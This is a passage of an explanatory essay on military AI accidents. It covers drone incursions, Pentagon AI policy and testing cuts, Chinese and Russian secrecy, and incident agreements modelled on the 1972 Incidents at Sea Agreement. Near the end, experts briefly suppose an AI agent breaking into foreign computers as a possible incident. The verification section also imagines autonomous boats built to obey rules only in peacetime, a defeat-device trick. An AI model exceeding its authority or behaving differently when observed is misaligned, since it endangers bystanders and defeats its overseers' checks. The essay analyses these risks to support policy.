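A drone could also plausibly stray into a NATO country, though the V2Us now at the front lack the range. About 20 longer-range Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot several down. Poland considered the incursion deliberate, while Russia said it had planned no targets there. Greater autonomy would make such disputes harder to settle, since even the side that launched a drone might not know why it had turned west. A stray drone would probably not start a war by itself. When a missile killed two people in a Polish village in November 2022, many people first blamed Russia, but the allies waited for evidence and within a day judged that it had probably come from Ukraine's air defences.

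There is less evidence about the software that Russia is putting into its command posts. It could produce a false report like the one about the Chinese ship, and junior officers might be reluctant to tell a superior that a system he had praised was wrong. No such case has become public in Russia, but that is very weak evidence that none has occurred, because the American one came out only through leaks.

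The evidence does not support the idea that Perimeter would start a nuclear war by mistake. Its known design requires both human involvement and the detection of nuclear explosions before a launch, and nobody has shown that AI controls it. An accident with Burevestnik or Poseidon is quite likely if Russia runs enough tests. It could spread radiation and be followed by lies, as Chernobyl was in 1986, but on present evidence it would be a nuclear accident rather than an AI one. The most likely AI accident from Russia is a more ordinary one, in which a cheap drone or an air-defence battery attacks the wrong people and Russia denies it.

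## Which other states could cause one?

Haste and secrecy also occur outside Russia. Five conditions make an accident more likely or more deadly in any state. The first is wide use of AI in the armed forces, which creates more chances for an error. The second is poor testing, which leaves more faults for soldiers to discover. The third is fear of reporting problems, because after a first failure commanders won't withdraw a weapon if nobody dares to tell them about its faults. The fourth is a government's sense that it is vulnerable, which gives it more reason to accept unproven software. The fifth is the use of AI in more dangerous systems, since an error in a program that controls missiles can kill far more people than the same error in one that schedules lorries.

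These conditions affect one another. A government that feels vulnerable tends to cut testing short as well as deploy early. Wide use is less clearly bad. An army that uses a tool every day will make more mistakes with it than one that has just bought it, but will also have more people who know where it fails.

### Does a secure arsenal make a state careful?

In the most developed argument about vulnerability, Horowitz reasons that AI can give a nuclear force speed and endurance but make it somewhat less reliable. A state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may accept that tradeoff, but it offers little to a state that already expects to be able to retaliate.

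Invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1% chance of a surprise nuclear attack in the next ten years, and that an automated launch system would add a 0.1% chance of an accidental launch. If the leader is 95% sure of being able to retaliate anyway, the system could help in only 5% of attacks:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%

That is half the added risk, so the leader should refuse. A leader who is only 20% sure of being able to retaliate would get a different answer:

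0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%

The possible benefit is now eight times the added risk, though the technology and the enemy are the same. The calculation favors the machine because it treats a failed retaliation and an accidental launch as equally bad, even though an accidental launch could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because of its nuclear role. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior, has shown more interest in nuclear weapons without crews. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might also be more tempted by automation.

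Horowitz also thinks that autocrats might accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces than other governments would. A ruler who wants to control everything may hesitate to delegate to a machine, but he may also distrust his soldiers, and a machine won't refuse an order or join a coup.

The United States fits the theory, as do Britain and France, which keep missile submarines at sea and pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over nuclear use. Russia fits only partly. It has Poseidon and Perimeter, but there is no public evidence that it has put AI in charge of nuclear warning.

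China fits Horowitz's argument worst. For decades, its small arsenal and poor early warning gave it good reason to doubt that it could retaliate. It responded by hiding its missiles and planning to retaliate after a delay, without automating the decision. Since about 2020 it has built hundreds of missile silos, and the Pentagon believes it is moving towards launch on warning. That posture needs satellites, radars and fast data processing, which is where AI would be most useful. China could therefore automate more of its nuclear warning as its arsenal becomes more secure, contrary to Horowitz's argument.

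This is a weak test because only nine states have nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot measure how confident their leaders are. Several of the confident states are also democracies, so it's hard to tell whether confidence or democracy makes them cautious. The theory also covers only nuclear forces. A government that trusts its nuclear submarines may still rush AI into its other forces, as the United States has done.

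### The American case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the policy on 9 January 2026, in a strategy memorandum for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not do quite what their users intend. He told officials to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release and to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

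One of the memorandum's seven leading projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Another is GenAI.mil, the platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini and opened them to three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly count, which can't be compared directly with the daily one. No other armed force is known to have given general-purpose AI to so many people so quickly.

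The Pentagon argues that its rivals will not wait. Its top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. Hegseth also wants soldiers to try new software early and report back within days. These early trials are the best part of his case because they address a real cause of accidents. Under the older process, soldiers often saw a system only when it was too late to change it cheaply.

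But quick feedback corrects only the faults that users can see. A clerk will notice that a chatbot has got a travel claim wrong, while a planner may never learn that a building on a target list had become a school. Thirty days is also very little time to find rare errors. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 faultless trials, or 1,000 a day for the whole month, and somebody has to check each one. The deadline applies to general-purpose models rather than the software inside a missile, but staff can use such a model to help choose targets.

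### Who checks the American systems?

The Pentagon cut its independent testing staff shortly before this expansion. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the reorganisation of the office that oversees operational tests, in which troops try out a weapon under realistic conditions. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office was cut by more than half, which was projected to save $300 million a year. Staffing later rose to 45 posts, still well below the earlier level. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the testing office had lost many of the people who assess individual weapons, and warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing if the shortage continued.

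Those cuts were part of a much larger reduction. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and the GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Some of those posts may have had nothing to do with safety, but the Pentagon can't easily know which ones did without a review.

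For a report dated 14 October 2026, the GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six of the ten said their teams had found risks in using the system in real operations. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after its release. The division that helps teach staff these principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

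Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable picture of the rest, and some were at an early stage. A good team should find risks, so the six projects that found them are less worrying than the three that did not know about monitoring. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify responsibilities. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

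The pressure for speed now extends to the kind of weapon involved in the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum on systems that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he told the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. He also told commanders to weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the system. Both instructions are reasonable when drones are killing soldiers, but the safety of the first will depend largely on whether officials count a new climate, or airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, as a material change.

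Other recent American rules are stricter. Software guidance that took effect on 8 September requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must also approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules could prevent some serious faults if enough qualified people remain to apply them.

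The United States is also better than most states at exposing its own failures. The GAO publishes its criticism of the Pentagon, and officials leaked the Chinese ship episode and the findings on Minab. But leaking a failure to a newspaper months later does much less to prevent a repeat than promptly reporting it to other crews.

### What American rules allow

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive requires officials to review whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

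The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area and time of an attack and then letting the weapon choose each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers, and objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon cites the same directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may describe what American forces do, but the directive permits more than that, since its definition covers weapons that need no operator after activation.

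American targeting doctrine has also moved towards autonomy. The military revised its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not announce the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's article as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the new guidance, the military expects a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor, and accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI's output. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

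The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, but the two fell out over this question. Anthropic said its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A supplier has commercial reasons to avoid blame for a disaster, but it also knows its models' failures better than most customers do, so this kind of objection deserves more weight than a general statement of unease.

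In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions because officials and experts still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A Senate committee had approved its own rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

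Trump's memorandum also requires testing and "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Another clause could make correction harder. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off its product during a war. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous flaw would have to find an official with the authority to approve the fix before it could shut the system down or substantially change it.

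Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, when drones were causing an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If Congress adopts that version, the organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would also help decide whether they work, a conflict of interest similar to one in the Soviet nuclear industry.

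### China

In the 2023 CNAS essay that compares AI with Chernobyl, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that China's disaster record and political system make an AI catastrophe more likely there. They wrote that AI would not be the first field in which Beijing's desire to speed up progress had "invited disaster". On this view, the danger comes from both haste and officials who conceal problems until they are too large to hide.

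Plenty of history supports them. When the Banqiao dam in Henan province collapsed in August 1975, the flood and its aftermath killed at least 26,000 people, and some estimates exceed 200,000. The hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended 12 sluice gates, but officials thought this too cautious and the dam had only five. The government kept the toll secret for decades. In 2003 officials hid the spread of SARS, and in Wuhan in January 2020 police reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid.

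China's railways provide evidence on both sides. On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, and a design flaw caused it to show a clear track when a train was ahead. Workers buried some of the wreckage within a day or so, which looked like a cover-up and caused public fury. But the government then slowed its trains, delayed new lines and published an inquiry that blamed both the equipment and senior officials. China has since built the world's largest high-speed network, with very few passenger deaths. Its political system can therefore learn from an accident, at least when passengers are filming it and the leadership wants the technology to succeed.

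Military accidents usually have few witnesses. American officials said in 2024 that a new Chinese nuclear-powered submarine had sunk beside a pier near Wuhan that spring, but China never confirmed it. In 2023, Xi Jinping replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. American intelligence reportedly found that corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. This is unconfirmed, but if it is even roughly right, people in charge of nuclear weapons were hiding serious faults from the country's leaders. The purge may also have taught their successors to hide faults more carefully.

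Drexel and Kelley's argument looks weaker on whether Chinese officials take AI risks seriously. In April 2025 Xi called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. A national safety framework published that September made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study and found military authors worried about poor data, untrustworthy systems and unintended escalation. In July 2025 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately.

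These warnings are more useful evidence than those in Russian newspapers because many of the writers work in the armed forces or the defence industry and discuss China's own weaknesses. But the warnings don't show how China tests its weapons. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, so the armed forces were adopting commercial models while experts wrote about the risks, much as in the United States.

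The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army is often seen as a safeguard, because an officer who must ask permission to fire will not readily let a program decide. This control makes an autonomous nuclear launch very unlikely and probably slows the use of autonomous weapons elsewhere. But as Horowitz points out, AI could also strengthen central command by letting a few loyal officers direct large numbers of drones. A single mistaken order or faulty update would then reach every drone. If jamming cut off officers in the field from headquarters, they might have to make decisions with little practice.

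China has also not fought a major war since 1979. Its forces have therefore had fewer chances to kill people with faulty AI, but also fewer chances to discover the faults. The first serious test could come near Taiwan, against American forces that are also using new systems.

The record supports a narrower claim than Drexel and Kelley's. China is likely to conceal a military AI accident and may be slow to learn from it. No public evidence shows that such an accident is more likely to begin there than in the United States, which has used more AI in combat.

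### Israel, Ukraine, India, Pakistan and North Korea

Israel has used AI to choose targets on an unusually large scale. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. At one stage it had marked about 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, although a check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, most of the resulting deaths were closer to harm that had been accepted in advance than to accidents.

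Ukraine puts new weapons into use unusually quickly. It is fighting for survival with fewer soldiers than Russia, so waiting a year for better tests could lead to more deaths than the faults would. Its drone crews also report failures to manufacturers within days. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and its worst accident would probably involve a long-range drone hitting something dangerous in Russia, such as a nuclear power station or a warning radar, or crossing into another country. In March 2022 an old Soviet-made drone carrying a bomb flew over Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, the Croatian capital. Nobody died, and both Russia and Ukraine denied that it was theirs.

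On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed about 124 kilometres inside nuclear-armed Pakistan. India said nothing in public for two days and then blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. AI had no known part in the accident. Pakistan tracked the missile and chose not to retaliate, but the launch happened in peacetime. The same accident would have looked like an attack in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days with drones and missiles and India used BrahMos missiles against Pakistani air bases.

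Pakistan is more vulnerable than India, which has a much larger army and economy. Missiles can cross the border in minutes. Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first and has developed short-range ones for use against an invading army. By Horowitz's reasoning, it should want software that detects an attack sooner. Little public evidence shows that it has such software, and its army has long made tight control of its weapons a priority. The greater danger may be that Indian AI makes Pakistan's missiles easier to find, so that Pakistani commanders want to disperse or fire them earlier.

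North Korea is extremely vulnerable, and its ruler punishes failure. It has perhaps 50 nuclear warheads and fears an attack on its leadership. A law it passed in September 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command. This may only mean that officers have advance orders to fire, and no evidence shows that a computer would make the decision. North Korea also has few sensors to feed such a computer. But officers who had lost contact with Pyongyang might have to guess why, and an AI system that wrongly reported an attack could mislead them. They would also know that Kim Jong Un punishes people who disappoint him. When a new destroyer capsized at its launch in front of him in May 2025, he called it a criminal act, and the authorities detained several officials.

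### Can anyone rank these states?

The table compares the states by the conditions that make accidents more likely and by the accident that seems most plausible for each.

| State | Military use of AI | Testing and bad news | Vulnerability | Most plausible serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very wide, from office chatbots to target selection | Smaller test staff, but strong auditors and press | Low for nuclear forces | False intelligence or a wrong target in a fast campaign |
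| China | Broad programme, little combat use | Open debate on risks, secret military accidents | Falling as the arsenal grows | A clash at sea or in the air near Taiwan |
| Russia | Many cheap drones, little advanced AI | Weak supervision, long-lasting secrecy | High, from fear of a disarming strike | A drone or air-defence battery attacks the wrong people |
| Israel | Heavy use in choosing targets | Officers reportedly knew of a 10% error rate | High sense of threat | Many wrong targets from one system |
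| Ukraine | Fast-growing use in drones | Quick reports from the front, little time to test | Extreme, without nuclear weapons | A long-range drone hits a dangerous site |
| India | Growing | Admitted its 2022 missile accident after two days | Moderate | A stray weapon enters Pakistan |
| Pakistan | Little known | Army secrecy | High, from India's larger forces | Commanders misread an Indian launch |
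| North Korea | Little known | Officials have reason to hide failure | Extreme | A false sign of an attack on the leadership |

Nobody has the numbers needed to rank these states by probability. No military AI accident has yet caused a global catastrophe, but the record is too short to rule out much. If a state had used such systems for five years without a catastrophe, its yearly risk could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Pooling five years from all nine nuclear-armed states lowers that limit only to about 6%, and it assumes that they all run the same risk, so it can't show which state is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

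The order can also depend entirely on what share of dangerous errors each state's checks miss. For example, a state that used AI ten million times a year and made a dangerous error once in a million uses would make ten such errors a year. So would a state that used it 100,000 times and erred once in 10,000. If checks missed 10% of the errors in the first state and half in the second, one error would get through in the first and five in the second. But if the first state's checks missed 60%, six would get through and the order would reverse. No government publishes this figure, and the United States may not know its own.

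Secrecy would distort a ranking further. The American entry above is based on audits, leaks and official documents, while the Pakistani entry is based mostly on the lack of them. A state that investigates itself honestly reveals more of its failures, so a ranking based on known failures would exaggerate the relative danger from open states. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

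Escalation also depends on at least two states. If Pakistan had mistaken the BrahMos for the start of an attack and fired back, its response would have turned India's accident into a war. The probability of that depends on how well Indian crews handle their missiles, how Pakistani officers interpret a radar track and whether the two governments are talking that day, so it can't be assigned to either country alone.

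## Can agreements prevent such an accident, or will they come only after one?

India and Pakistan already had a military hotline when the BrahMos missile crossed their border in 2022. Pakistan still complained that nobody had told it what was happening. A 2005 agreement obliges the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Agreements can make such an accident less dangerous, but only if they cover the weapon involved and officers are willing to use them.

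### Rules for accidents rather than arsenals

The best-known arms-control treaties limit the weapons a state may own. A limit on warheads means fewer weapons that can fail, but it doesn't set out what states should do when one does. Under agreements about accidents, states keep their weapons but promise to notify each other of certain activities, explain what went wrong, keep their forces apart or give up some especially dangerous uses. Most of these promises are *confidence-building measures*, steps short of a treaty limit that make states less likely to misread each other.

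The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental nuclear war on 30 September 1971. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each would announce missile launches that went beyond its territory in the other's direction. Each would also report unidentified objects on its warning screens, or interference with its sensors, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

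To keep this last promise, a government would have to tell its enemy that it may be about to misjudge an attack, which governments find hard to do. After the American false alarm of November 1979, it was the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who raised the matter, in a secret letter to President Jimmy Carter.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 regulated ordinary naval behaviour. American and Soviet ships had spent years shadowing, blocking and sometimes hitting each other. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. They also agreed to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés and to meet every year to review what had happened.

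The agreement worked under difficult conditions in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war without a serious collision. But it could not prevent deliberate collisions, such as the one in February 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the Americans had a right to be there.

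An agreement can save lives even if it only partly succeeds. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) gives the example of the Himalayan border, where India and China had agreed in 1996 and 2005 on rules that discourage the use of firearms. The rules did not prevent the fighting of 2020, but soldiers mostly fought without guns, which probably reduced deaths. Each side could tell whether the other was following the rules because soldiers can see whether their opponents are holding rifles.

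CNAS suggests measures of all four kinds for AI. Armed forces could announce where they will send autonomous systems, talk directly when one behaves strangely, and keep such systems out of demilitarised zones and airliner routes. Nuclear powers could promise never to automate a launch decision and never to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that are meant to return. The states that signed the launch promise would mostly be ones that already kept to it, so the others would lose little if one cheated.

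The wording of a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines matters, because Moscow could argue that it does not cover Russia's Poseidon drone, which is sent out to explode, as a missile is. A ban on automated launch also has a drawback if it rules out systems like Perimeter, which may give leaders a reason to wait rather than launch on a doubtful alarm.

### A collision between two uncrewed boats

CNAS also proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the one from 1972. It listed possible elements but did not draft a full text, so the distances and times in the following example are invented.

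Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. Under the agreement, each gives notice that up to six boats will be there in June. Every boat shows a particular pattern of lights and broadcasts a signal that identifies it as uncrewed. It must stay 500 metres from the other navy's vessels, slow down within two kilometres of them, and never imitate an attack.

These rules have to be programmed into the boats, because nobody would have time to apply them by telephone. Two boats heading towards each other at 30 knots each close the last two kilometres in about 65 seconds and the last 500 metres in about 16.

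CNAS suggests a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only if it is fired on first. An agreement to adopt this rule would also have to define an attack so that a collision does not count as one. Otherwise, if one navy's armed autonomous boat lost track of another navy's in heavy rain and rammed it, the damaged boat could treat the impact as the first shot and return fire, and both navies could say that they had followed the rule.

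So neither boat fires. Both stop and transmit a collision signal, and the other boats in the area withdraw to points the navies agreed on in advance. The duty officers speak on a dedicated line within minutes. The navy whose boat rammed the other says it gave no such order, and the other navy can check part of that claim against its own radar record, which shows whether the boat swerved alone or with others. The attachés exchange details over the following week. If the boats have trouble in rain, the navies can increase the distance at their annual meeting.

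In the earlier example of the boat that rammed a frigate, the captain had to guess what the collision meant. Here each side knows in advance what should happen after an accident, so a boat that keeps going, or three more that close in, would be a much clearer sign of attack.

Several parts of this arrangement could fail. Jamming might block the collision signal. A navy might broadcast the "uncrewed" signal from a boat carrying commandos, and after one such trick other navies would stop trusting the markings. CNAS warns that a marking people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none, since many systems switch between degrees of autonomy. The navies may also race to recover the wreck. In December 2016 a Chinese ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China kept it for five days. The agreement should therefore specify who may touch a disabled boat.

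Keeping autonomous boats out of the strait altogether would be safer, but governments would find that hard to accept. They send the boats there partly to support their claims to the water, and withdrawing them could look like giving up those claims.

A country can more easily show restraint when the craft it lost had nobody aboard. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. But if ramming a drone carries little risk of retaliation, a navy may be more willing to do it deliberately, and an agreement about accidents does little to prevent that.

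### Which agreements have lasted?

States have tried to restrain weapons for centuries, mostly without success. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) surveyed these attempts for CNAS in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* and found that success depends on whether states want restraint and can make it work. In deciding whether they want it, governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is, and military value usually matters most. Restraint is easier to make work when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, each side can check on the other, and only a few states have to agree.

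The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held so far. The rule is simple, and armies can win without such lasers. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines collapsed even though states wanted them. Under older law, a warship that captured a merchant ship was supposed to look after the crew. Submarine commanders obeyed for a while, but a submarine that surfaced to do this could be rammed or shelled, and they stopped.

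A rule that every armed drone must keep a radio link to its operator could fail in a similar way, since jamming would ground the drones of any army that obeyed it.

By these tests, an incident agreement has better prospects than a ban on autonomous weapons. It takes away no weapons, two navies are enough to start it, and each can see whether the other complies. A general ban would have to cover weapons that armies value and bind dozens of possible producers, and diplomats still dispute how to define autonomous weapons. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launch falls in between. Only nine states would have to make it, and most have little wish to automate the decision, but outsiders could hardly check whether they kept it.

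Scharre and Lamberth add that armies at war obey such limits mainly because they fear the enemy would retaliate in kind. That fear works for poison gas, which each side can threaten to use, but it works badly for accidents because an army cannot deter an error that nobody intends. The motive for preventing accidents has to be self-interest, which is strong here because neither navy wants its own boats to start a war.

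A country's interest in helping a rival improve its weapons testing is less clear. If American engineers taught Chinese engineers how to find rare faults in targeting software, China's weapons would make fewer mistakes but would also work better against American forces. CNAS raises this problem but does not resolve it. As a compromise, countries could share how their testing offices are organised but not their technical results. Or they could share the methods that matter most in peacetime, such as those for preventing collisions, and keep secret the ones that matter in combat.

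### Checking behaviour instead of code

Software is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count and later recount. A drone looks the same whether it waits for an operator's approval or chooses targets by itself, and a technician can load a different program an hour after the inspectors leave. Few armies would hand over the code, and even a full copy would not let experts predict everything a neural network will do.

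CNAS proposes writing rules about behaviour. A navy can measure whether another navy's boat keeps its distance, even though it can't read the boat's code. Evidence also accumulates with each encounter. If two navies' boats meet 300 times without breaking the 500-metre rule, each navy can be 95% confident that the other's boats break it in fewer than one encounter in 100, provided that conditions stay the same. At ten encounters a week, reaching 300 would take 30 weeks.

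Conditions may change, and a state can arrange for them to. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut the engine's pollution only during them. A navy could likewise program its boats to follow the rules in peacetime and switch to another mode on the first day of a war. Rules about behaviour are therefore good for preventing accidents between forces at peace, but they do little to limit what those forces can do in battle. They are still valuable, because an accident is most likely to start a war in peacetime or in a crisis.

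Hardware can also provide some evidence, as the missing modems in the later V2Us did, but this kind of check usually happens after an attack.

After an incident, the dispute is likely to be about records. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of every attack by such weapons. A computer can reduce the record to a short code called a hash. Changing even one digit of the record produces a different code. If a navy hands over the hash within minutes of a collision and the full record a month later, the other side can check that nobody edited the record in between. The method cannot prove that the record was originally accurate, but it leaves a navy much less time to falsify it.

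### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have produced many statements on military AI and few commitments. The table shows where the three largest military powers stand.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Wrote it | Has not joined | Has not joined |
| Texts from the military AI summits | Endorsed those of 2023 and 2024, but not 2026 | Endorsed only that of 2023 | Has endorsed none |
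| Statement on human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Joined | Joined | Took no part |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | For in 2023 and 2024, against in 2025 | Abstained in 2023 and 2025 | Against in all three years |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Opposes binding rules | Favours a ban on a very narrow class | Opposes binding rules |
| New START's limits after February 2026 | Wants a treaty that includes China | Refuses to join one | Offered to keep them for a year |

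The Political Declaration deals most directly with accidents. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have joined. They make non-binding promises to test military AI throughout its life, train people to recognise automation bias, and build systems that people can switch off if they behave unexpectedly. The final version dropped an early draft's call for human control over nuclear weapons.

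International summits on military AI have lost support as their texts have become more specific. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, China declined to endorse a more detailed text. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did.

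President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from the White House and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. Neither government said how compliance would be checked. A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

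Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, if the American account is right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the agreement covered any "major military operation". A single drone attack or a collision in a strait would fall under the first version but probably not the second. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

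Washington and Beijing have made less dramatic but more promising plans. At a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to finish a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They have not yet defined an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that examples could include an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. One expert, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

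A channel designed around civilian AI companies might not suit an incident involving a misfiring drone. The US and Chinese militaries hold their own talks, and a new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month, officers in Shanghai reviewed how the two forces had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). Those rules date from 2014 and already resemble the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Adding rules on uncrewed vessels to them would be much easier than negotiating a treaty.

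But dangerous encounters have continued under those rules, and China has treated military contact as a favour it can withdraw. It suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If China cuts off contact during a dispute, a hotline is of little use for explaining an accident that happens then.

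States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. Its members can act only if they all agree. A review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate because Russia, the United States and others opposed one, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

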